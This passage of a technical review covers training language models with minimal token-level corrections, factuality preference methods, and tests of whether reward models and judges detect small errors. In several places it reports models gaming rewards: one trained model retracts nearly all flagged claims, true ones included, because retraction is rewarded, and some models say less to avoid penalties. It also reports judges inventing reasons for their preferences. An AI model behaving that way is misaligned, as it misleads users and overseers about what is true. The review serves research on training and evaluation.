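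The comparison with rewritten solutions is more informative about local correction. The same model used the same kind of reference solution, but rewrote its whole attempt instead of one step. Training on these rewrites gave scores 6 points lower on average over the four tests. A replacement step is usually under 200 tokens, while a full answer averages nearly 7,000, so a locally corrected text consists almost entirely of words the model would have written anyway. Of all the training texts in the study, the locally corrected ones were the most probable under the original model. The reference solutions were among the least probable, and SFT on them left the model worse on average than no training.

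### Edits of one or two tokens

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* uses much smaller corrections. Its main model, Qwen3-32B, has to solve problems while following an instruction about how to reason, such as using only capitals, avoiding commas, writing in a given language or staying under a word limit. Before training, it followed these instructions 13% of the time.

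Suppose the model must solve the pencil problem without commas and begins "There are 17 boxes, each with 24 pencils". An editor finds the first violation and makes the smallest repair, here removing the comma so that the next token after "There are 17 boxes" is "each". The model continues from the repaired text until it breaks the instruction again, and the editor makes another repair, up to ten times. The study discards answers that still don't comply. Simple scripts do the editing for capitals, commas and most of the word limit, and GPT-5 does the rest.

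The training target starts as the single token where the edited text departs from the original. If the model's next token is still the one from its original answer, the target grows one token at a time until the model takes a new course. On average it is less than two tokens long. With *E* as the set of corrected tokens and *M* as the set of tokens the model wrote after corrections, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\mathrm{KL}_t$$

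The first term raises the probability of each corrected token *y\*<sub>t</sub>*. In the second term, KL<sub>t</sub> measures how far the model's predictions at position *t* have moved from the original model's. In the offline version, the edits come from a fixed set of the original model's answers. In the online version, the model keeps producing new answers during training, so the edits correct mistakes it still makes.

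### Training on all the tokens or only the corrected ones

One of the baselines used exactly the same edited answers as the offline version, but applied SFT to every token. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, and in the last row the accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench without any instruction:

| Test | Before | SFT, same text | SFT on GPT-5's answers | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
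|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instructions | 13 | 40 | 92 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
| The same, on new kinds of prompt | 21 | 57 | 97 | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| New instructions | 2 | 5 | 63 | 30 | 68 | 34 |
| Mathematics | 61 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

Restricting the loss to the edited spans, with the same training text, raised compliance from 40% to 87%. The SFT run had no KL term, so the fairest comparison is with an offline run that also had none, which still reached 85%.

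The study attributes the difference to accurate credit assignment, but the weight on each token could also explain it. If ten of an edited answer's 2,000 tokens are corrections and the SFT loss averages over all tokens, as is usual, the corrections make up 0.5% of the loss, whereas the edit loss has a separate term for them. The other 1,990 tokens are the model's own samples, so training on them mostly keeps it as it is. The gap was widest for the word limit (7% for SFT, 99.9% for offline editing), where the editor corrects little more than the point at which the reasoning stops. Under either explanation, SFT makes poor use of the corrected tokens, but the study doesn't include an SFT run with extra weight on them, which would show whether the other tokens do harm or just outweigh the correction.

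This seems to conflict with Intervention Training, where including the model's own text in the loss helped. But both methods needed a way to keep the model close to its old behavior. In edit-based training, the KL term did this, and removing it cut compliance with new instructions from 68% to 30%. Intervention Training had no KL term in its SFT stage, and training on the model's own text may have had the same effect.

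GRPO received a reward for each compliant answer and reached 64%. It made no progress on the instruction to reason in JSON, which the model never followed before training. GRPO gets no signal from such failures, but an editor can correct each of them. On a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano, GRPO reached 13%, compared with 79% for offline editing and 96% for online editing.

Online editing did best on the instructions it trained on, but it was only half as good as offline editing on new ones, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. The study's untested explanation is that online edits come to focus on the last remaining violations of the six trained instructions, while offline edits keep covering the full range of early failures. Both versions slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics, by 4 points offline and 2 online, with the online figure varying by about 2 points between runs.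 SFT on complete answers by GPT-5 lowered it by 18 points.

### From commas to calculations

A forbidden comma is easier to train away than a wrong product. A short script can find it, and the same correction applies in every answer, so thousands of edits teach one rule. Correcting 78 to 68 teaches the product of 17 and 4 but doesn't obviously help with 23 × 8. The corrections in Intervention Training also differ from problem to problem, which may be why they helped so much less on new problems. The edit study leaves substantive reasoning errors to future work, so its 87% is evidence that a one-token loss can teach a general habit, but not that it can teach arithmetic.

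One of its experiments partly concerns substance. The model learned to draft a reply, review it against a constraint such as a list of forbidden words, and revise it if necessary. The editor, here GPT-5.4, corrected reviews that missed a violation as well as faulty revisions. Accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on prompts with one constraint of a trained type, but fell from 93% to 91% on other types. The trained model followed the procedure in 92% of its responses, but it flagged and revised only 18% of 631 faulty drafts, and 62% of those revisions worked.

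### The missing comparison with DPO

The edit study's untested DPO loss uses the corrected span as the chosen text and the original span as the rejected text. The two spans have no long shared suffix, so according to the derivations, this loss should cause little of the damage that DPO can do to whole answers. In mathematics, the closest thing to a test of this loss is Ko and colleagues' training on single tokens at cliffs.

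In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) compared losses on whole corrected answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to change only the faulty steps, corrected about 4,000 wrong mathematics answers from Qwen3-8B. The edits were only loosely minimal, because the filter accepted corrected answers in which up to 60% of the text was new.

SFT on the corrected answers steadily damaged the model's ability to follow general instructions, while DPO on the same pairs did not. To find out why, Lin and Han trained a third model on the corrected answers alone, with the loss

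$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\right)$$

This loss has no rejected answer, yet it prevented the damage as well as DPO did. Its gradient fades once the corrected answer is much more likely than under the reference model, whereas SFT keeps raising the answer's probability. The protection therefore came from measuring progress against a reference, not from showing the model its mistakes.

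Both losses that used only corrected answers also made the wrong answers more likely, because the two share most of their text. DPO made the wrong answers much less likely, but the corrected ones stopped gaining probability. Lin and Han therefore use one term to raise the probability of the corrected answer and another to lower that of the wrong one, and report an average gain of 6.2% across mathematics and other tasks. A loss on the edited span alone would more directly avoid making the wrong answer more likely, since it never raises the probability of the shared opening.

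### Whose text should come before the correction

Intervention Training and edit-based training are both based on the assumption that a correction works best inside the model's own answer. In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on logic puzzles. During reinforcement learning, a stronger teacher model wrote part of the answer, and the student was trained to match the teacher's predictions on that part. When the teacher took over after the student had written 512 tokens, instead of at the start, average accuracy rose from 45.9% to 50.7% on one puzzle, from 14.8% to 19.3% on Minesweeper and from 0.6% to 3.5% on a third.

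Later tokens might be more informative because early ones often restate the problem. Yang and colleagues checked this by having the teacher write the first 512 tokens too. Accuracy on Minesweeper dropped substantially, so the student's own opening mattered. But the teacher took over at a fixed position, whether or not the student had made a mistake, and could write up to 4,096 tokens. The experiment therefore supports building on the model's own text but provides little evidence about correcting exactly at the error.

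Another reason to cut the answer off before the mistake comes from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher supplies target probabilities for every token of the student's own answer, errors included. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) points out that after an error, the teacher is only predicting how the answer continues, which can reinforce the wrong path. After "17 × 4 = 78", for example, a teacher may well favor "340 + 78 = 418". In the paper's experiment, the student came to match the teacher more closely while its accuracy on new problems fell.

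The amount of correction also matters. In *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a second model reviewed answers as they were being written, cut them at the first wrong step and added a correction of up to 64 tokens. The results were best when corrections made up 2% to 4% of the text, and heavy correction was worse than none. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 35.5% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 17.7% for GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7%, compared with 52.7% for GRPO. The correcting model scored 43.1%, which the larger model could surpass with GRPO alone, and this may be why corrections helped the larger model so little.

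### Finding the error in the first place

All these corrections depend on finding the mistake. Chen and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to identify the exact first wrong token reliably, so they look for the first wrong step. But in one of their examples, the model noticed its own sign error and reached the correct value of −1, and the reviewer rejected the fix and supplied the wrong sign, which led to a final answer of 1. Because corrections can be wrong, they don't use them as SFT targets. They base the reward on the final result, so an answer spoiled by a bad correction counts as a failure. Intervention Training guards against bad corrections with a filter that checks whether a new step can lead to success, but not whether it replaced the first real mistake.

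Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, give reason to doubt that a reference solution makes a model good at finding errors. They showed three Qwen3 models partial answers and asked whether everything so far was correct. Even with a worked solution to the problem, the models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the partial answers that contained an error. When the same models had to continue from an error, the worked solution raised their success rate from 49–66% to 75–89%. A model given the solution can evidently recover from an error without recognizing what went wrong. The task in Intervention Training is easier, because the attempt is already known to have failed, but the model's replacement steps could also succeed without the model recognizing the error.

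Qiu and Agarwal also trained two of the models on verified corrections. This made corrections to new problems more probable, but the models didn't recover from errors more often than after training with the distillation method used for comparison. Training on corrections alone lowered average accuracy on five competitions by 7.3 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. The pilot was small, with 20 to 25 test questions per model, most of which the models could already answer. Its corrections also came after the error instead of replacing it, so it doesn't contradict the gains from Intervention Training. But it does weaken one piece of evidence for those gains, that replacement steps for unseen problems became more probable after training.

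## Factual corrections: one name, date or number in running text

A model that gives the wrong year for a Nobel Prize can't check it by redoing a calculation, as it could if it had written "17 × 4 = 78". If the model sometimes recalls the right year, a correction only has to make that year more likely. If it never does, the correction has to add a new fact, which has side effects.

A factual answer also mixes true and false sentences that don't depend on one another. Suppose a model writes two short biographies of the physicist Marie Curie:

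> A. Curie was born in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913.

> B. Curie was born in Kraków. She studied at the Sorbonne. She married Pierre Curie in 1895. She died in 1944.

Biography A has one wrong date. It says Curie won the chemistry prize in 1913, but she won it in 1911. Biography B gets two facts wrong, her birthplace and the year of her death, which was 1934. A judge who counts true sentences prefers A. DPO then makes all of A more likely, including the false 1913, and all of B less likely, including the true sentences about the Sorbonne and the marriage.

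The preference data may also rank the wrong answer higher. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) points out that annotators often prefer a fluent or confident answer that is wrong. Its method corrects such preferences with one factuality label per answer, which the paper presents as an advantage because nobody has to mark individual tokens. However, a label for the whole answer doesn't show which of its sentences are false.

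### Leaving sentences out of the loss

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep DPO's loss but compute the margin from only some of the sentences:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in }y_c}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i)}\;-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in }y_r}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j)}$$

Here each sentence *s* has the probability that the model gives it after the prompt and all earlier sentences.

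| Text | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences in A | up | up |
| "in 1913" in A | up | no push |
| True sentences in B | down | no push |
| False sentences in B | down | down |

The mask stops rewarding 1913 but doesn't penalize it, and the year 1911 never appears in the training data. If an editor corrected A and used the original as the rejected answer, Mask-DPO would instead raise the probability of all four sentences in the corrected version and lower that of only the last sentence in the original. The shared opening would gain probability, as it does with a likelihood term.

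Gu and colleagues sampled several answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of about 8,000 questions. They used ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect false statements, to check every sentence. For each question, they then paired the answer that had the highest share of true sentences with the one that had the lowest. The table gives results on 177 new questions. FactScore is a separate method that splits answers into single facts.

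| Training | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | True facts (FactScore) | Number of true sentences | Number of false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 461 | 476 |
| Plain DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% | 447 | 206 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 548 | 161 |

Plain DPO, which uses no mask, achieved about two-thirds of Mask-DPO's improvement by either measure. The gains were much smaller on FactScore, perhaps because ANAH-v2 had also selected the training pairs. Plain DPO slightly reduced the number of true sentences, while Mask-DPO increased it, as one would expect if penalizing true sentences does harm. By FactScore, however, the two methods produced almost the same number of true facts per answer.

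The training and test questions had no topics in common, so the model can't have improved by memorizing corrected facts. Covering more topics helped more than adding questions on each topic. Training on one question from each of 2,682 topics led to a score of 69.0%, compared with 65.0% for three questions from each of 894 topics, the same total. Gu and colleagues suggest that training helps the model keep neighboring topics apart. In support, they trained Llama on the topics closest to the test topics, as measured by its own embeddings, and it scored 73.4%. When they used the most distant topics, it scored 68.9%. Two random groups differed by only 0.6 points.

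They also argue that training changed the model's knowledge, because the trained model kept an advantage when ANAH-v2 picked the best of 256 answers, though it shrank from 23 points with one answer to 13. A factuality percentage can also rise because answers contain fewer claims. On biographies, which were absent from the training data, the FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of true facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, while false ones fell from 31.6 to 15.2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a similar score with nearly twice as many true facts.

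### Corrections to single details

Two years earlier, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators rewrite only the wrong segments of a model's image descriptions, such as an object that wasn't there or a wrong count. Each pair consisted of the original description and its corrected version. There were 1,400 prompts, and the descriptions averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The loss was DPO with five times the weight on tokens in the corrected segments.

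The published reduction of 34.8% in the hallucination rate refers to objects. Counting all kinds of error, the share of answers with at least one fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The ablations show where that improvement came from:

| Training | Any error | Wrong object | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on human-labeled image questions | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 |
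| The same, then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 |
| The same, then DPO with extra weight | 55.5 | 21.9 | 14.4 |

Half of the total improvement came before the model saw any corrections. Most of the rest came from the corrections, and the extra weight added little. The two-point difference between the last two rows is only three answers on a test of 146 prompts, and plain DPO did better on numbers. The model's informativeness score also rose from 33.4 to 40.0, so it didn't improve just by saying less.

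Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, use pairs that are even closer to one-token corrections. Their models read up to 64,000 tokens of regulations and extract the requirements. The rejected answer changes exactly one detail of the correct one, for example "70 MPa" to "75 MPa" or "shall" to "should". On Qwen2.5-7B, these were the shares of details that came out wrong:

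| Training | All details | Numerical limits | Financial filings | Clinical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| SFT | 19% | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| DPO, ordinary rejected answers | 15% | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| DPO, one changed detail | 11% | 9% | 15% | 14% |

This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of similarity, and the near-identical pairs gave better results. The method adds a likelihood term for correct quotations, but the error rate was still 12% without it. The result doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, because Liu and colleagues measured errors in new answers, not the probability of the chosen ones. Much of the text after a changed limit may also be equally likely after either value, in which case the derivations predict little damage.

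The last two columns show transfer from regulations to other kinds of document. In all these tests the prompt contained the right value, so the model could improve by copying details more carefully. It could not do this when writing a biography from memory, because the prompt would not contain the details.

### Fewer errors or fewer claims

Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer is especially likely to teach a model to say less. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured errors in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions based on supplied documents. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were wrong, but 94.7% of groups of eight answers included at least one with an error. A penalty on a whole answer therefore falls mostly on correct text, and the model can easily avoid it by writing shorter answers.

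BALTO gives each wrong token a weight of −1 and spreads an equal total reward over the tokens of true claims. If biography A has one wrong token, 1913, and 20 tokens in true claims, each of those 20 gets +0.05. The other words in the sentence about the chemistry prize get zero. An answer with no errors gets no reward from this rule, so the rule does not encourage the model to pad its answers with safe facts. Models trained with BALTO gave the most faithful answers in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 3.1 points over the strongest alternative.

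Image descriptions show the problem of omission more directly. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a combined score for avoiding false objects and mentioning real ones. GRPO with credit for whole answers lowered the score from 73.2 to 66.5, because the model mentioned fewer objects. The paper's own method, which rewards each part of a sentence separately, raised it to 79.6. But the method also rewards every newly mentioned real object, which would encourage fuller descriptions even without precise credit. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly rewards text answers for covering facts that the original model had already learned.

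### Rewards from the model's internal features

Checking every claim by web search is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replace most of that checking with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. To train them, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked about 5 million names, dates, numbers and other claims in answers by Gemma 3 12B, using web search, and found 23% of them unsupported. The method then works in four steps:

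1. One probe marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, such as "1913".
2. A second probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimate whether the passage succeeded.

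That last estimate is the main part of the reward. A correction can earn up to 0.95 and a retraction up to 0.65, while maintaining the claim earns nothing. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes them harder for the model being trained to exploit.

A correction is a failed fix if it doesn't address the error. An example would be changing "Chemistry" to "Physics" in biography A but leaving 1913. Before training, 72.9% of Gemma's attempted corrections of false claims were failed fixes and 14.7% succeeded, even though the prompt specified which claim was in doubt. As with the replacement steps in mathematics, giving the model the location wasn't enough for it to make the correction.

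Training improved this, but mostly by teaching the model to withdraw claims. These are averages over three runs, with one attempt per flagged claim:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claim fixed | 4% | 17% |
| False claim properly withdrawn | 13% | 36% |
| True claim, flagged by mistake, maintained | 37% | 0% |

The last row is strong evidence against a general habit of checking. A model that checked would keep at least some true claims, but the trained model dropped nearly all of them. The reward encourages this, since keeping a claim earns no reward and more than 85% of the flags are correct.

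The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, using the best of 32 attempts at each correction and inserting the corrections into the answer as the model writes it. It has three parts:

- **10 points** come from the trained model making fewer false claims without any monitoring. It made as many checkable claims as before (63.4 per answer, against 63.6), so it didn't achieve this by saying less.
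- **35 points** come from the effect of the inserted passages on the rest of the answer. After correcting itself, the model made fewer false claims, while the total number of claims fell by only 7%.
- **13 points** come from the passages actually fixing or withdrawing errors, after subtracting the true claims they spoiled.

With the same probes and inserted passages, the untrained model already achieved a reduction of about 31%. More than half of the reduction therefore doesn't require changing the model's weights, and most of it comes from the model being more careful after it sees a correction in its own text. In about 3% of answers, the model was too careful. In one, it retracted its claim to know the legal case it was discussing, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it said.

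Prasad and colleagues also applied SFT to the labeled corrections and retractions. This reduced hallucinations by 39% with monitoring, but without monitoring the model made as many false claims as before. They ran this comparison only once.

### Facts the model did not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the missing fact in training. They asked PaLM 2-S short factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question and collecting 17 answers per prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

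The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm while the model had learned only a few of them, but accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned more. According to a linear fit, learning a training set made up entirely of unknown facts lowers accuracy by 8.3 points, while learning an equally large set of known facts raises it by 7.3 points. After long training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly was 56%, compared with 96% at an early stopping point. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on questions about kinds of fact that weren't in the training data.

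Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another study in which newly learned answer words became more likely even in unrelated contexts. A correction from 1913 to 1911 could then make 1911 slightly more likely as the date of other events, much as in the bag-of-words model.

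Training worked best on facts the model already got right only some of the time. It led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right and 37.5% for unknown ones, each at its best stopping point. This suggests that correcting 1913 to 1911 is safest if the model already writes 1911 in some of its answers. The study covers SFT on short answers with one model from 2023, so it's less certain that the same holds for preference pairs.

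Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers, but not when it wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers should have been better, yet training on them lowered the score from 49.2% to 39.4%. The trained model wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, and most were false. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in prompts, but the model may also have learned to state details it could only have known from the document.

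The alternative is to train the model to decline questions it can't answer. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the real answers, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right. But the "I don't know" training reduced correct answers to 36.3% of all test questions, so the model also declined some questions it could have answered.

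*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) adds a penalty to SFT that lowers the probability the model gives to doubtful factual tokens, without adding hedging words or supplying a replacement. The penalty applies only if the token would remain the model's first choice. A model that always writes its most likely token would therefore normally still write 1913, but with less confidence. The method improved results on factual tests, although a stronger penalty reduced general ability.

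### Whether a corrected fact reaches its consequences

Correcting a model's date for Marie Curie's chemistry prize from 1913 to 1911 should also change its answer for the gap between her two Nobel Prizes from ten years to eight. Its answer for her birthplace should still be Warsaw. Most evidence on whether this happens comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a model's weights directly to replace one fact.

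*SUIT* (2025) compares its editing method with two earlier ones on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterwards:

| Question | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, with another name for the subject | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| A logical consequence of the edit | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Two-step questions, first type | 48 | 50 | 26 |
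| Two-step questions, second type | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other facts about the subject that should stay the same | 60 | 50 | 22 |

The two better methods changed the fact whichever name was used for the subject. But they seldom updated other facts that follow from the change, and they often altered facts that should have stayed the same.

In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), a model edited to change who Alice's father is still names the old father's wife as her mother. ChainEdit applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, queries the model for the new father's spouse, and edits both facts together. Any error in the rule or the model's answer carries over into the edit, and the rule can give the wrong mother if the father has remarried. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also lists the facts that an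 edit should leave unchanged. When the president of the United States changes, the first lady should change too, but the capital and the currency should not.

Training on preference pairs changes a model differently from direct editing, so these percentages may not apply. But a pair that differs only in the year, 1911 or 1913, contains nothing about the interval between the prizes. The editing results suggest that developers who want the model to get the interval right should include it in the training data.

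## Detection tests: whether models and graders can find the error

Every training method described so far needs someone or something to notice the mistake, such as an annotator who prefers the biography with the right date or a step scorer that flags "17 × 4 = 78". If a grader misses the wrong digit in 418, it may rate the wrong answer higher, and training then teaches the error.

Most automatic graders are reward models or judges. A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer, trained as a classifier to give a whole answer one score. A judge is an ordinary language model that reads one or more answers, writes an assessment and then gives a score or picks a winner.

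### Comparing an answer with a slightly altered copy

In an early test of both kinds, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, used Korean answers that people had rated highly. An annotator planted false information in each answer by changing words, a sentence or a paragraph, and three reviewers then looked for the error. Son and colleagues dropped 34 answers because the reviewers couldn't find it, which left 54 with errors that all three could see. Two judges then assessed each altered answer on its own:

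| Size of the planted error | Answers | Noticed by GPT-4o | Noticed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The judges did much better when they saw the altered answer next to the original. GPT-4o preferred the original in 67% of pairs and Claude in 69%. GPT-4o named the actual error in 26 of the 54 pairs and Claude in 32, up from 9 each when they saw only the altered answer. However, GPT-4o made up a reason for preferring one answer in 13 pairs, and Claude did so in 16.

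Two reward models preferred the original in only 43% and 39% of the same pairs. On ordinary pairs, whose answers came from different models and had very different human ratings, they were right 89% and 90% of the time. Evidently they could tell good answers from poor ones, but not true answers from nearly identical false ones. The scores below 50% don't show that they preferred errors, because random guessing would get 21 or fewer of the 54 pairs right (39%) about one time in fifteen. These reward models had also trained on English data, which may have made Korean facts harder for them.

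*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in English. One example correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and its altered copy wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A version of the wrong answer with a few extra words got 4.66, more than the correct one.

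RM-Bench measures how style affects reward models by presenting each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The best of nearly 40 reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, picked the right answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the styles differed, its accuracy averaged 67.8%, with 89.0% when the right answer was more elaborate and 46.6% when the wrong one was. This supports using minimal pairs, since automatic labels are more reliable when the two answers look alike.

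Even the 74.7% overstates how well the model detects small errors. Many of the pairs test safety, where one answer refuses a request and the other complies, and Skywork-Reward got 95.7% of those right. Averaged over all styles, it scored 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, where guessing would give 50%.

### The position of the error

A reward model may detect a wrong date at the end of an answer but miss it at the beginning. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Long-form RewardBench* with answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement in one copy of an answer and a similar true statement at the same point in another, so that the presence of an insertion wouldn't reveal which copy had the error. A second set used harmful statements instead of false ones. Longer answers were tested at more positions, and the two sets together contained 7,200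 pairs.

As a judge, GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as answers got longer. It missed errors in the middle more often than those at either end. A later version of Skywork-Reward, a classifier, was better at judging long answers but did best when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pairs used to train such classifiers differ mostly in their later parts. Position may also matter because the classifier normally computes its score at the last token, far from an early mistake.

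If that pattern holds for other reward models, early corrections followed by long explanations pose two problems. This reward model is least likely to label such pairs correctly, and according to the derivations, DPO is most likely to make the right answer less probable when it trains on them. But Huang and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2024, and left out reasoning problems because an inserted error would break the logic. Nothing later in their pairs depended on the false statement, whereas a wrong product in a calculation usually affects the steps that follow.

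For reasoning, Huang and colleagues compared complete right and wrong solutions averaging about 6,000 tokens. Most classifiers picked the right one about 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can work through a problem before choosing, reached 90.2%. When Gemini scored each solution separately, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, partly because they counted ties as failures. A judge can pass this test by solving the problem and comparing final results, without finding the step that went wrong.

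### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these tests use planted errors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared planted errors with natural ones on factual questions. A reward model had to pick the one accurate answer out of four. Some of the wrong answers contained natural errors from models answering normally, and others came from models told to make subtle factual errors. The task was hardest when all the wrong answers were natural.

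Malik and colleagues don't report the size of the gap, and the test may understate it. They kept a question only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was accurate, and this removed about 30% of the questions. Natural errors that one of the two judges missed would mostly have been removed.

One possible reason for the gap is that a model's natural mistakes are ones it assigns a high probability, and a grader built on a similar model may rate them as equally likely. A model that miscalculates 17 × 4 is more likely to write 78 than 93, and 78 also looks more believable to a reader.

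A grader that misses planted errors will probably miss natural ones too, so the failures in the earlier tests remain informative. A high score on planted errors is weaker evidence that a grader can find errors in general, because the grader may do worse on natural ones.

The size of an error can matter more than whether it was planted or natural. The planted errors in *RewardBench 2* are whole answers written to be wrong, which may contain several false statements. Son and colleagues also planted errors, by changing words, and the judges almost never noticed them in a single answer. A one-token edit could therefore be harder to detect than a natural wrong answer with several mistakes.

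The same caution applies to training data made by planting errors. RISE and the pairs of regulatory requirements improved models' answers to new questions. TAB-PO makes its errors more like natural ones by drawing the wrong labels from those the model has previously confused. But none of these studies tested whether the trained model became better at detecting natural errors.

Reward models have also improved since the first tests. On the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, where guessing would score 25%, the Skywork-Reward model that scored highest on *RM-Bench* got 69.9% right. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, got 84.6%.

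### Naming the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a grader can find an error, which picking the better of two answers doesn't require. It uses 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve models, with mistakes the models made naturally. The grader has to name the first wrong step or say that every step is correct. In the five-step pencil solution, only step 4, "17 × 4 = 78", would be the right answer. Step 5 also has a wrong result, but only because it uses the 78.

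The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A grader that approves everything therefore scores zero. The table gives the average over four sources of problems, along with the easiest source (GSM8K) and one of olympiad difficulty (Omni-MATH):

| Grader | Average | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
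| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 53.5 |
| PRM trained on human step labels | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on resampling | 31.5 | 47.9 | 23.8 |

These scores are two years old, and even then o1-mini's 87.9 left little room for improvement. The two best models in the table reason at length before they answer. PRMs judge each step without writing out any reasoning, and the best one scored well below those two.

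Math-Shepherd's score is low partly because its training labels estimate how often continuations from a step reach the right result, not whether the step itself is correct. The resampling experiments showed that continuations often stop reaching the right answer at a step other than the one with the written mistake. A scorer can therefore predict success well and still pick a different step from the one a mathematician would mark. The two PRMs also started from different base models, so the type of label can't account for the whole gap.

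People can also find it hard to locate an error. A gap in an olympiad proof, for example, may not have a clear location the way a wrong digit does. Zheng and colleagues used annotators who had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% to 67% of the faulty ones, depending on the source, compared with 80% to 96% of the correct ones.

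The annotators also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had a correct final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions on Omni-MATH. An outcome reward, which checks only the final answer, would credit these wrong steps.

The most recent comparison of PRMs on this test supports the same conclusion as the first. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a PRM that scored 9.2% higher than an ordinary supervised one trained in the same setup. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an older model, by 4.2% on MATH problems. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step labels, had the best overall score. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step annotations, did very badly.

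### Scorers that approve most wrong steps

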